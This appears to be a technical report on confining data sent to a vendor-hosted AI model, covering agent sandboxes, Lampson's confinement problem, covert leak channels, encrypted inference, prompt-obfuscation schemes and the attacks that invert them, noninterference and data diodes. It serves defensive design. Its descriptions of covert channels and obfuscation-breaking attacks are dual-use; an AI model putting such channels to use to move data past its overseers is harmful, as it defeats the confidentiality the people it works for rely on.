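# What isolation can guarantee when an AI model runs on its vendor's infrastructure

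## Who holds what when the model runs at the vendor

Isolation means keeping a program away from data and systems it should not access. The usual method is to run the program in a sandbox, a restricted environment on a machine that belongs to whoever wants the protection. This method does not fit a hosted AI model, which runs on the vendor's machines. The customer's software sends text to those machines over a network and gets text back, but the customer never receives the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour.

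Organisations that build on such a model are often accountable for the whole system, to a regulator or to their own clients, but control only part of it. In this report, an organisation in that position is called the evaluating party, and it may be a customer or an outside tester. It holds the data and the business logic, which is the code, rules and tools around the model that determine what goes into a question and what an answer can cause. The vendor is the company that runs the model on infrastructure it controls. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, a training page for developers, describes the same division, in which the model "doesn't run your business logic directly" but returns a structured request that the developer's code carries out.

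Security engineers would say the two parties are in different security domains. A security domain is a set of systems under one authority and one security policy. The US military's secret and unclassified networks are separate domains, and so are an insurer's data centre and a vendor's. The boundary between two domains is the set of points where information or commands pass from one to the other, and there is usually more than one. These points include the connection that carries prompts and any software update that the vendor ships into the customer's network.

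### An insurer with 5,000 claims a day

Suppose an insurer uses a vendor's model to triage 5,000 claims a day. For each claim, the insurer sends three coded fields giving the claim type (one of 32), amount band (one of 16) and region (one of 8). It withholds the claimant's name, diagnosis and bank account. The model returns one of four decisions, either alone or, in a second version of the system, with a free-text reason of up to 200 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models read and write).

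The coded fields allow 32 × 16 × 8 = 4,096 different messages, so each claim carries at most 12 bits to the vendor, and a bare decision carries at most 2 bits back. At 5,000 claims a day, that is at most 60,000 bits (7,500 bytes) out and 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes) in. The free-text reason can carry much more. Even 12 bits can sometimes identify a claim, because a rare combination of codes may appear only once in a day. Someone who knows of a large fire in a small region could probably pick out the claim.

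The insurer has to trust different components depending on what it wants to guarantee. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. Suppose the policy is "no diagnosis reaches the vendor". If the model has no tools, the base is the insurer's own code that strips the record down to three fields, plus the machines that code runs on. The vendor's computers are outside the base because they cannot reveal what they never received. If the policy is instead "nobody outside the insurer learns the amount bands except to triage the claim", the base also includes every machine at the vendor that handles the prompt.

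### One request, step by step

An example with one tool shows the full cycle. The tool lets the model look up how many claims the same customer filed in the past year. In a plain API call (an application programming interface, the address where one program takes requests from another), the insurer's own code controls the whole exchange.

The business logic first builds the prompt. It reads the claim record, copies out the three codes, and adds the instructions and a description of the lookup tool. This happens in the insurer's domain, where only the insurer can see, change or store anything. Once the prompt is sent, the insurer can no longer withhold any field it contains. The vendor also learns from the tool description that a claims-history lookup exists and what input it takes.

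Encryption protects the request on its way to the vendor but ordinarily ends there, because the vendor's servers need readable text to run the model. The vendor can then read the prompt, copy it, add its own instructions, and choose which model processes it, all without the insurer seeing. The contract's retention terms set how long the vendor may keep the text.

The vendor sends back either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The insurer's code can therefore read the call before anything happens, and can refuse, alter or log it. But the code cannot detect whether someone at the vendor edited the text after the model produced it.

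The tool runs next. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. When a server tool runs a search, the results arrive in the same response as the answer, so the insurer cannot inspect the call in between.

The claims lookup is a client tool, so its result stays with the insurer until the insurer's code sends it on as new input. OpenAI's *Function calling* uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. After the customer's code fetches the temperature, it sends back the tool definition, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output together to get the answer. Each turn adds to what the vendor has seen, so the insurer, which planned to send three fields, has now sent four.

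The vendor, in turn, would have no way to find out if the insurer rounded the number or invented it.

### When the vendor runs the loop

An agent is a model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools as it goes. Its harness is the program that builds each prompt and passes the tool calls along. Customers who use the plain API write their own harness. Anthropic also sells a ready-made one, Managed Agents, which in its standard form runs on Anthropic's servers, as does the sandbox where the agent's code executes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the conversation history, sandbox state and agent's outputs accumulate on those servers.

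KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that customers have been able to supply the sandbox themselves since May 2026. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how this works. The customer runs a worker, a process that polls a queue at Anthropic, claims a session and downloads what the agent needs for it. Claude, Anthropic's model, runs on Anthropic's side and issues tool calls. The worker executes each call locally and posts the result back.

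Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, promised that "files and repositories don't leave" the customer's perimeter. This is accurate for the files themselves, but their contents can leave, because tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic so that the model can work out its next step. If an agent asks the worker to print a two-page claim file, the file stays on the insurer's disk, but the worker posts the printed text as the tool's output, and both pages are then in the session history at Anthropic.

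Anthropic is more explicit about this for Claude Code, its programming agent, which has a similar option. According to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, the company receives prompts, responses and tool results, "which can include code that Claude reads". *Self-hosted environments* adds that even when customers send their model requests to Amazon's or Google's cloud instead of to Anthropic, the conversation still reaches Anthropic through the stream of session events, and Anthropic stores the transcript.

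Some published advice is hard to reconcile with this data flow. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* recommended the set-up for agents that work on "data that cannot leave your network boundary", but the same page described tool outputs flowing to Anthropic. Red Hat, the software company, tested the product and repeated the recommendation. In its write-up, Red Hat states both that execution results stay on the customer's infrastructure and that results go back to Anthropic. The write-up mentions "sanitized results" at one point but describes no step that sanitizes them.

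The advice can still work if the tool computes on the protected data locally and returns only what is allowed to leave, such as a count or a yes-or-no answer. Protection then depends on what the tool returns. A lookup can return three codes without violating the insurer's policy, but returning the claim file even once violates it. A general command shell, which Managed Agents includes as a built-in tool, is about the worst choice here because it can print any file its process has permission to read.

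Anthropic's *Security model* for self-hosted sandboxes makes the customer solely responsible for the worker's image, network rules and permissions, none of which Anthropic inspects. The worker uses the same key to poll the queue and to submit results, so someone who steals it may be able to feed the model false results until the customer revokes the key. Memory stores, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, remain at Anthropic with their version history, and the worker holds a copy during the session. Shell commands can alter that copy even when the store is read-only, and later tool calls may then read the altered text.

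Tunnels, released as a research preview alongside the sandboxes, let an agent at the vendor reach a database inside the customer's private network. They carry requests in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. A small program on the customer's side opens a connection to the network company Cloudflare and keeps it open, so only an outgoing connection crosses the customer's firewall. The requests travel the other way, from Anthropic into the customer's network. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* warns that "outbound-only" describes who opens the connection, not which way the requests go.

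The tunnel has an inner encrypted layer that runs from Anthropic's servers to a proxy inside the customer's network. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, Cloudflare therefore cannot read the payload, but it does receive the host's address and a fingerprint of it, along with the timing and volume of traffic. For the insurer, that is probably enough to tell a busy claims day from a quiet one. Anthropic reads everything that passes through the tunnel because it is one of the two ends. The proxy is also Anthropic's software, so the customer's trusted computing base now includes vendor code on the customer's side of the boundary.

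In November 2026 Anthropic opened a private beta in which the customer runs the harness and sandboxes and holds the credentials and session history (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, Vonk (2026) compared the announcement with the documentation, without running the beta, and pointed out that every model call still leaves the perimeter with the contents of whatever files the agent has read. A list of permitted hosts limits where the agent can connect but does not restrict what data reaches the model.

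| | Plain API call | Self-hosted sandboxes | Self-hosted Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Customer | Anthropic | Customer |
| Shell and file tools | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Working session history | Customer | Anthropic | Customer |
| Model | Vendor | Anthropic | Anthropic or a cloud provider |
| Results of tool calls go to | Vendor | Anthropic | Whoever runs the model |

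In the right-hand column, the customer is roughly back in the position of a plain API caller, but with a harness that the vendor wrote. Vonk found that when the customer calls Anthropic directly, each request also carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, and no setting removes them. These identifiers contain no names or content, but they let the vendor group related requests, which it could not obviously do with 5,000 separate 12-bit messages.

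### An outside tester with a secret test set

An outside tester uses the same plain API call but has a different problem, which is keeping its test questions secret. Suppose a research group has 500 unpublished questions that measure some ability. A model that has trained on them can score well without having the ability. The group can keep the answer key and do the scoring on its own machines, but it has to send the model the questions, so one complete run puts all 500 on the vendor's machines in readable form.

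An insurer can reduce a claim to three codes and still get a usable decision, but a tester has to send the full question. The tester also has to use the model on sale, because the results are meant to describe a product that other people will use. The vendor can usually recognise the tester's account, and it has an interest in the score. One option is to run the test in an enclave, a hardware-protected environment designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory.

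### The sandbox turned around

In an ordinary sandbox, the untrusted program runs inside and the machine's owner observes it from outside. The system that Red Hat tested, for example, combines Anthropic's worker with OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that NVIDIA started. OpenShell withholds all network access and credentials at first, and the owner grants what the task needs. When a program inside opens a connection, OpenShell computes a hash of the program's file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and checks it against the rules. When the session ends, the worker destroys the sandbox.

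Each of those powers comes from owning the machine. The insurer cannot take a hash of the model that answered its prompt, cut the vendor's server off from the network, or wipe its disk afterwards. A sandbox on the insurer's side can still stop code that the model wrote from reaching the table of bank accounts, but it does not contain the model. Red Hat describes the set-up as suitable even for air-gapped sites (sites with no outside connection), where the only permitted traffic goes to Anthropic's work queue. But that connection leads to the untrusted computation, and the tool results have to travel to the same vendor.

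The insurer has to find out three things before it vouches for the system. The first is whether its data stays secret. The diagnosis never leaves the insurer, so the insurer can answer this for the diagnosis from its own code. The three codes go to the vendor's machine, so the insurer needs something that restricts what that machine can do with them. This is the old problem of confinement, which is how to prevent a program from passing what it receives to anyone but its caller.

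The insurer also has to ask whether the system's effects are limited. The prospects for this are better, because a reply does nothing until the business logic acts on it, and a system that accepts only four decisions can do only what the insurer has attached to those four. Effects become harder to limit as the agent gains tools. Asking a person to approve each action is a weak substitute for a built-in limit, since Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Managed Agents keeps credentials out of the sandbox and has a proxy attach them to outgoing requests, but Pogorelec's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) notes that this covers only MCP tools and "supported API calls".

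Managed Agents logs every model call, tool call and result, and a customer can reconstruct a whole run from that log, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. In the November beta, the log sits in the customer's own database. But Vonk found that when a safety filter declines a request sent directly to Anthropic, another Claude model, possibly a less capable one, may answer by default. Anthropic picks the substitute, and the customer learns of the switch only by reading the session back. A setting turns the substitution off. Even then, the insurer's server cannot observe which model computed an answer, so the log's record of the model is only as reliable as the vendor's response.

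## Confinement: can a caller stop a program on another's machine from leaking?

The insurer's three codes end up in a program that someone else wrote, on a machine the insurer cannot inspect. Users of shared computers in the early 1970s had a similar worry. They ran other people's programs on their own data and wanted some assurance that the data would not get back to whoever wrote the program.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who calls a program, the service, and gives it data that the service's owner may want. For example, a customer might enter a year's income into a service that computes tax, and want the tax figure back without the owner learning the income. Lampson calls the service confined if it can pass information to nobody but its caller.

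All three parties share one computer, and the core of its operating system, the supervisor, decides what each program can use. By 1973 programmers already knew how to stop a service from reading files that the customer had not given it. Lampson saw two remaining dangers: the service might do its job badly, or it might leak. A customer who gets wrong answers has them as evidence and can demand compensation, but a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

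### How a program leaks, and Lampson's rules against it

Some leaks are simple. The service can keep the income in its own memory until the owner calls and asks for it. It can write it to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends. It can also send the income in a message to another program the owner is running.

A program can also leak information less obviously through the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. For example, a charge of $10.37 instead of $10.36 can carry information. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

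File locks can leak data too. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A service that is only allowed to read a file can open it to mean 1 and close it to mean 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson used two more files as clocks, one to signal that a bit is ready and one to confirm that the owner's program has read it. With those three files, the service can send out the whole income bit by bit without writing anything.

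The service can also send data by alternating between heavy and light use of the machine, which slows down and speeds up the owner's program running at the same time. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the load has any effect on the program's speed.

Lampson's rules first require a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Total isolation, in which the program makes no calls on any other program, is then enough to confine it. Lampson considered this impractical because even asking the supervisor to open a file is a call. An implicit call also occurs whenever the supervisor pauses one program to run another.

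The more lenient transitivity rule lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or if the same confinement applies to it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. The supervisor can block leaks through files and messages by fairly ordinary means, but the program could still leak information through the bill and the load it puts on the machine.

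For these, Lampson's masking rule makes the caller determine everything that the service puts into the channel, including the customer's bill. Lampson compared this to a purchase order, where the owner publishes prices, the customer works out the charge, and the service can refuse the job. Under the enforcement rule, the supervisor holds the service to what the caller specified, for instance by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Since this may take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much information gets out.

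He offered all this as a plausibility argument. He doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and his doubt proved justified over the next two years.

*A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Lipner, 1975) treats storage and timing channels separately. For storage channels, it proposes proving that the operating system never lets a borrowed program write in violation of a formal policy. Timing channels depend on the program and its author both being able to perceive time. Lipner suggested a way to close them, but wrote that it seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", as quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University (2007).

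Information could leak even through storage under one of Lipner's candidate rules, the high-water mark, which gives each new file the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. Saltzer (1975) pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* that if other programs can see that the files exist, a program can send information through the number of files it creates. By creating between 0 and 1,023 files, it can send 10 bits. A stricter rule, which stops a program from writing anything less secret than what it has read, appeared to avoid the problem. The people in this exchange overlooked a channel even though they were designing the whole operating system.

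### The argument against confining a hosted model

In Lampson's terms, the insurer is the customer, the model and its serving software are the service, and the vendor is the owner. But the vendor also runs the supervisor, whereas Lampson's owner had to get the data past a supervisor that somebody else ran. The vendor can copy the prompt from memory or read its own logs, so it doesn't need to leak data through file locks.

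A model's weights ordinarily stay the same while it answers, so the model alone may well be memoryless, but the servers around it may not be. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, they store the session history. The insurer could ask for a memoryless service but has no way to enforce that.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Confining a program takes a supervisor that controls every channel through which the program can send information.
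2. The caller has to trust that supervisor.
3. When a model runs at the vendor, the supervisor is the vendor's, and the vendor is the party the caller wants to keep the data from.
4. So the caller cannot confine the model.

The conclusion concerns what the caller can bring about. A vendor may confine its own model very well, and some probably do.

Contracts and audits are the natural reply to the premise about trust, but I think the reply is weaker than it looks for an organisation that has to vouch for the system. Lampson asked only that the customer believe the supervisor will not leak, and a retention clause backed by an auditor's report is a reason to believe it. If that satisfies the insurer, the vendor confines the model on the insurer's behalf and the argument no longer applies. But a contract deters best when a breach is likely to be discovered, and a leak, unlike bad work, usually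 leaves the customer no evidence. An auditor can reduce that problem by examining the vendor's systems, though the insurer then relies on the vendor to have shown the auditor all of them.

A third party's hardware can take the supervisor out of the vendor's sole control. If the model runs in an enclave, the insurer relies on the chip's maker and on whoever checked the software inside. Where such an arrangement exists and works, the premise that the vendor owns the supervisor is false.

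It is also false when the vendor publishes the weights and the insurer runs the model itself. Total isolation is then fairly practical, because a language model that only answers questions needs no network or files once its weights are in memory, and the insurer can run it on a machine that nobody else uses. This doesn't help an insurer that wants a model whose weights the vendor keeps private.

The remaining reply accepts that the vendor controls everything and makes the data unreadable to it.

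### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, a client encrypts 3 and 4 and sends both ciphertexts to a server. The server combines them into a third ciphertext without learning either number or their sum, and the client decrypts the result to get 7.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) applies this to language models. The client encrypts its prompt. The server runs the model on the encrypted prompt, using unencrypted weights, and returns a result that only the client can decrypt. This hides the prompt from the server and the weights from the client, as an insurer and a vendor would both want.

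The method is slow for two main reasons. First, CKKS, the encryption scheme that Yu and colleagues used, supports only addition, multiplication and shifting numbers around within a ciphertext, so every other function in the language model has to be approximated by a polynomial. Second, each ciphertext supports only a limited number of multiplications in sequence before the server has to refresh it with a slow operation called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that Yu and colleagues measured for one of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The approximations hardly affected accuracy on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the approximated model scored 71.6% and the original 71.3%.

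Computing on encrypted data has quickly become faster. THOR, a system from 2025, took about ten minutes to run BERT-Base, a much smaller and older language model. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans the work automatically and ran THOR's method in under half a minute on one graphics processor. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a 128-token prompt, and *TurboFHE* reports timings for a prompt of about the same length.

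| Source | Encrypted task | Nvidia GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, as You and colleagues report it | Run BERT-Base once | One A100 | 602 s |
| You and colleagues | Run BERT-Base once | One A100 | 24.6 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Generate one token, Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 97 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt, Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | Read a prompt with 128 private tokens, Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s |
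| You and colleagues | The same | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |

The insurer's computing needs depend almost entirely on what output it wants. Choosing one of four decisions takes little more than a single reading of the prompt. If each prompt fits in 128 tokens, 5,000 claims at 94.5 seconds each take about 131 hours of H100 time, so six H100s running around the clock could keep up with a day's claims. That is expensive for triage but feasible. If the insurer also wants a 200-token reason, at 97 seconds per token, each reason takes more than five hours, and a day's claims would occupy about 1,100 A100s. Faster methods will probably reduce that, but these times are for a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most customers pay vendors for.

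Where homomorphic encryption is practical, it therefore defeats the argument that a caller cannot confine a hosted model. The vendor's program can still send anything to anyone, but it has the caller's data only as ciphertext. The argument holds only for a model that reads the caller's data in plaintext.

Even where the overhead is acceptable, encryption alone does not establish which model answered. Yu and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn the caller's data. A server that secretly ran a cheaper model would also return a valid ciphertext. The vendor also has to set up the encrypted service, because an ordinary API expects readable text.

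### Disguising the text

*AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) proposes a method that a customer could use through an ordinary API. The customer keeps a secret table that swaps each token in the model's vocabulary for another. In the paper's toy example, the table pairs "come" with "world" and "here" with "cup", so "come here" reaches the vendor as "world cup". The customer's software reverses the swap on the reply.

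A model cannot use this language without further training, so the customer fine-tunes it through the vendor's API on examples in the disguised language. The table also helps, because it pairs tokens that look different but have related meanings. With the swap alone, average scores fell to between 35% and 40% of the originals, close to guessing on these mostly multiple-choice tests. After fine-tuning on 450,000 examples, four models kept about 82% to 87% of their average scores on seven benchmarks.

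Kim and Kang then tried to break their own scheme. Matching token frequencies against public text recovered less than 0.01% of tokens. With 1,000 leaked pairs of plain and disguised text, an attacker recovered under 0.22%, or about 6% when it pooled leaks from customers who shared a table. An attacker with the fine-tuned weights recovered 0.11%. Kim and Kang treat access to the weights as their strongest scenario, but it is the normal one for a customer who fears the vendor, since the vendor hosts the model.

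Kim and Kang claim no formal guarantee, and they note that message length, timing and punctuation stay visible. I also see a risk in their use of training examples from Magpie, a public collection. A vendor that guessed the source might match disguised examples to the originals, by length and by the pattern of repeated tokens, and recover much of the table. Kim and Kang do say that large amounts of matched text make recovery easier, but they put that case outside the scheme's scope. A customer could lower this risk by training on private text.

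The other worry is specific to the insurer, whose 5,000 daily prompts differ only in three codes. Frequency matching works poorly on a vocabulary of 100,000 mostly rare tokens, but it would probably work much better on 32 claim types if the vendor knows roughly how common each type is. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report) (2026)*, which presents another scheme with a secret token swap, describes its output as a substitution cipher that keeps the original's token frequencies.

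Other disguises have done badly against outside attackers. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) attacks nine schemes, though not AlienLM. Many of these disguise embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside a model. The attacker knows how the scheme works but not the customer's secret, so it builds copies of the scheme with its own secrets. These copies produce as many pairs of plain and disguised text as the attacker wants, and it uses the pairs to train a model to turn disguised text back into words. Because the copies differ from the customer's version, the attacker also trains the model on the customer's disguised messages. It masks varying amounts of each message and trains the model to make consistent predictions regardless of the amount masked, which requires no plain text from the customer.

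This attack recovered 73.5% of tokens in a set of film reviews protected by ObfusLM, one of the stronger schemes, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. On medical questions sent to Llama-3-8B, it recovered 80% of all tokens and 77% of the sensitive ones, such as medical terms and numbers. Even simple matching against public embeddings almost completely broke SentinelLMs, which Kim and Kang call the work closest to theirs.

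Schemes that add enough random noise did resist recovery. One of them, DP-Forward, held recovery on the medical questions to about 8%, but it made the model's answers worthless. Huang and colleagues found a milder trade-off between usefulness and secrecy in simple classification of whole sentences, where some noise-based schemes preserved both. The insurer's four-way triage looks more like that task than like answering medical questions, so noise might work for it if the vendor offered an interface that accepts embeddings.

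*When Shuffling Fails (2026)* describes an attack on a scheme that disguises the model's cache with a secret scrambling. The cache stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed. The attacker submits a text that repeats one token many times and uses the resulting cache entries to estimate the scrambling. The attacker can then recover which tokens occur in each block of a victim's text and guess their order.

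*Rashid (2026)*, however, describes a test in which a language model failed to undo an unknown substitution cipher in several languages. For most of the languages, it took the text for English. This suggests that an employee who pastes a disguised prompt into a chatbot may not be able to decode it, at least with the models of early 2026. The result offers little reassurance against an attacker who trains a model for this task. AlienLM may be harder to break than similar schemes, but an insurer that must vouch for secrecy should treat disguised text as text the vendor can read.

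### Data that never enters a message

The insurer cannot apply Lampson's rules on the vendor's machines, but it can apply them to the machine that writes the prompts. The guarantee it can get there is based on an idea called noninterference.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a machine on which users issue commands. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting those issued by G's users doesn't change the output that H's users see. SRI, the institute where they worked, explains this in terms of security domains, where nothing done in one domain can influence what the other later sees. For the insurer, G is the clerks who enter diagnoses and H is the vendor, so the vendor should see the same messages whatever the clerks enter.

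Call the withheld data W (name, diagnosis and bank account) and the released data R (the three codes). Let U be random numbers that the insurer's software draws independently of everything else. Let K be everything the vendor knows or generates without the insurer's help, including its model, its own random draws and any gossip it has heard. The insurer builds its messages M only from R, U and the vendor's earlier replies A:

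M₁ = f₁(R, U)

A₁ = g₁(M₁, K)

M₂ = f₂(R, U, A₁)

A₂ = g₂(M₁, M₂, K)

and so on. Now change the diagnosis and leave R, U and K as they were. M₁ stays the same, because f₁ does not use the diagnosis. A₁ stays the same, because the vendor computes it from M₁ and K. M₂ then stays the same too, and the same reasoning carries through to the last message. The vendor sees an identical exchange whatever W contains, which is noninterference.

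The result also holds for probabilities. The whole exchange is a function of R, U and K, and U carries no information about the rest. So, for any possible value w of the withheld data,

Pr(W = w | exchange, R, K) = Pr(W = w | R, K).

Someone who already knew R and K would learn nothing more about W by reading the exchange. The vendor, which has K and the exchange, therefore cannot know more about W than that person does.

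This holds even if the vendor is dishonest, because g can be any function. A reply might contain the instruction "include the diagnosis next time", but f₂ has no diagnosis to include. An agent with a general command shell does not have this protection.

The insurer can get this property by running the message builder as a separate process that receives only R. This is an instance of Lampson's confinement problem, but here the insurer owns the supervisor.

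The insurer can still get the details wrong. The claims-history lookup feeds a count into the next message, so the count belongs in R from then on. A claim number computed from the policy number depends on the claimant, even though it may look random. If clerks keep psychiatric claims away from the model, the absence of a message reveals something about a diagnosis. The timing of a message can also reveal something if the software waits for a check on the diagnosis before sending it. The insurer may combine a reply with withheld data, for example to pay an approved claim into a bank account, as long as the outcome never affects a later message.

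Suppose the insurer does all this correctly and sends the codes for a hospital stay, a medium amount and a large region. Two claimants with these codes, one with cancer and one with a broken hip, have identical messages. If one in 50 claims with these codes concerns cancer, a vendor that knows nothing else about the claimant can infer only a one-in-50 chance of cancer from the message, however good its model is.

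### When the released codes identify the patient

Suppose that one of the eight regions is a small group of islands, that one of the 32 claim types is dialysis, and that two islanders are on dialysis. A local newspaper has written about both. When the insurer sends the codes for an islands dialysis claim, anyone at the vendor who has read the newspaper can narrow the claimant to those two people. The amount band may show which one it is.

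The message builder never used the name or the diagnosis, and the equation still holds. Both sides equal one half for each patient's name, because R and K together had already revealed nearly everything. Goguen and Meseguer stated that their approach does not cover such inference of unauthorised information from authorised information.

The outside tester has the same problem in a simpler form. Its answer key is W and its questions are R, and a model that can solve the questions can work out the key from them.

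The insurer can estimate how exposed its claims are. If 5,000 claims fell evenly across the 4,096 possible combinations of codes, about 30% of them, or nearly 1,500 a day, would have a combination no other claim shared. Real claims bunch together, so the true number is probably lower, but the claims that were still unique would be the unusual ones, which are the easiest to recognise. Identifying someone from a unique claim requires outside knowledge, and the insurer cannot know what the vendor's staff have read.

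The insurer can remedy this by releasing less. Without the region there are 512 combinations, and if claims are again spread evenly, fewer than one a day would have a combination to itself. Rare types of claim could still stand out, so the insurer might also merge dialysis with other long-term treatment, or withhold any claim that shares its codes with fewer than ten others that day. That last rule depends only on the codes, so it does not reintroduce withheld data. Each of these steps gives the model less information, and the insurer can measure the effect by rerunning past claims, ideally on a model it hosts itself.

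## Data diodes and one-way flow

The insurer's message builder withholds the diagnosis only while its software works as intended, and an attacker who takes over the machine can rewrite the software. Firewalls have the same weakness. Some intelligence agencies and nuclear plants therefore use a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends.

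### How a diode works

The preferred design sends data as light. Waterfall Security's *Cross-Domain Solutions*, a guide from a company that sells such devices, describes one circuit board with a fibre-optic transmitter and another with only a receiver. The receiving board has no light source, so it cannot send anything back.

*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode built from about $70 of ordinary network parts. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. The design uses two media converters, which turn the electrical signals of a network cable into light and back, and a splitter that divides one beam into two. One beam goes to the receiving converter. The other loops back to the sending converter, which cannot set up its connection without an incoming signal. The receiving converter also contains a transmitter,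 so Story and den Besten left it unconnected and taped over its port.

The name "data diode" doesn't guarantee that hardware enforces one-way flow, so a buyer has to check how the device works. *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as an appliance that lets data travel only one way, and doesn't mention hardware. Waterfall Security warns that some products sold as data diodes are ordinary computers running software. Others are "unidirectional firewalls", which restrict only which side may open a connection. Once the connection is open, data flows both ways, as it does through Anthropic's "outbound-only" tunnels.

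Most network programs expect replies, which a diode cannot carry. TCP, the protocol under most web traffic, starts with a three-message handshake and then requires the receiver to acknowledge the data. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes the usual remedy, a proxy on each side of the diode. The sending proxy completes the handshake, acknowledges the data and sends only the data through the diode. The receiving proxy opens a new connection to the destination. Engineers call this a protocol break. An acknowledgment therefore confirms only that the sending proxy has the data.

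### The price of having no way back

A receiver behind a diode cannot request a lost packet again. In Story and den Besten's Linux tests, 99.99% of losses occurred because the receiving program read packets too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Other faults caused the loss of about one packet in 50 million. Losses came in clusters. Netcat, a basic tool with no protection against loss, completed only 93.89% of 10,000 one-gigabit transfers.

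One remedy for packet loss is repetition. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends each group of 100 packets twice, so it can survive a run of up to 100 lost packets. The other remedy is an error-correcting code. The program lidi computes repair data from the original, and the receiver uses it to rebuild missing data, up to a limit.

| Program, at full speed on Linux | Extra data sent | Transfers completed | Average time |
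|---|---|---|---|
| pydiode | None | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | 100% | 100% | 2.35 s |
| lidi | 2% | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% | 100% | 1.61 s |

Each row covers 10,000 transfers, and even zero failures in that many would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 3,300. pydiode ends each transfer with a hash of the data, so the receiving side can detect a bad file, but someone then has to tell the sender by another route.

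Interactive sessions are harder to support, and sending extra data doesn't help. Waterfall Security points out that almost all programs that use TCP work by question and answer, so a proxy that fakes the acknowledgements still has no answer to deliver. Databases can avoid this problem with what NIST defines as a *unidirectional gateway*, which combines one-way hardware with software that copies a whole database to the far side. Users there can query the copy.

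This works because the database's contents exist before anyone asks for them. A model produces its decision on a claim only after the claim arrives, so the equivalent of copying the database would be copying the model.

### Secrets behind one diode, machinery behind another

A diode can point into a protected network or out of it, and the two arrangements protect different things.

Secret networks use diodes to import news reports, video feeds and software updates without letting anything out through the diode. The reasoning is that if information cannot leave a system, its secrets are safe even when an attacker has compromised it. Story and den Besten trace this reasoning to the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules from the 1970s for keeping classified information from people without clearance.

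A document carrying malware can still pass inwards through a diode, and the malware can then delete files or corrupt the analysts' work. It cannot send data back out through the diode, but it may be able to use another route. Waterfall Security mentions USB sticks, insiders and ultrasonic signals, which can carry 10,000 to 20,000 bits per second from a computer's speakers to a nearby microphone.

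An industrial plant uses a diode to send temperature and pressure readings to engineers and suppliers, and no command can come back through the diode to open a valve. This matches the Biba model, in which a less trusted system that cannot send anything to a more trusted one cannot corrupt it. The diode does not keep the readings secret, because anyone who controls the receiving network can read them. Malware that reached the plant another way could also send trade secrets or false readings out through the diode.

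One link can protect against both attacks and leaks. In an example from Waterfall Security, border posts send passport records to a central authority through one-way gateways at both ends. The gateway at the border post keeps attacks from coming back to the post, and the gateway at the authority keeps personal records from leaking out.

A diode that only lets data into the insurer's network would keep the claims secret from the vendor, and one that only lets data out would keep the vendor from tampering with the insurer's systems. The insurer wants both protections, but it also needs to send claims to the model and receive an answer, which requires data to flow both ways.

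### The Pump, which lets receipts through

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, tried to allow a very small return flow in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*. They considered a low-security computer that sends messages to a high-security one. The sender needs receipts to know what to send again, but with ordinary receipts, malicious software on the high-security computer can leak secrets by choosing when to accept each message.

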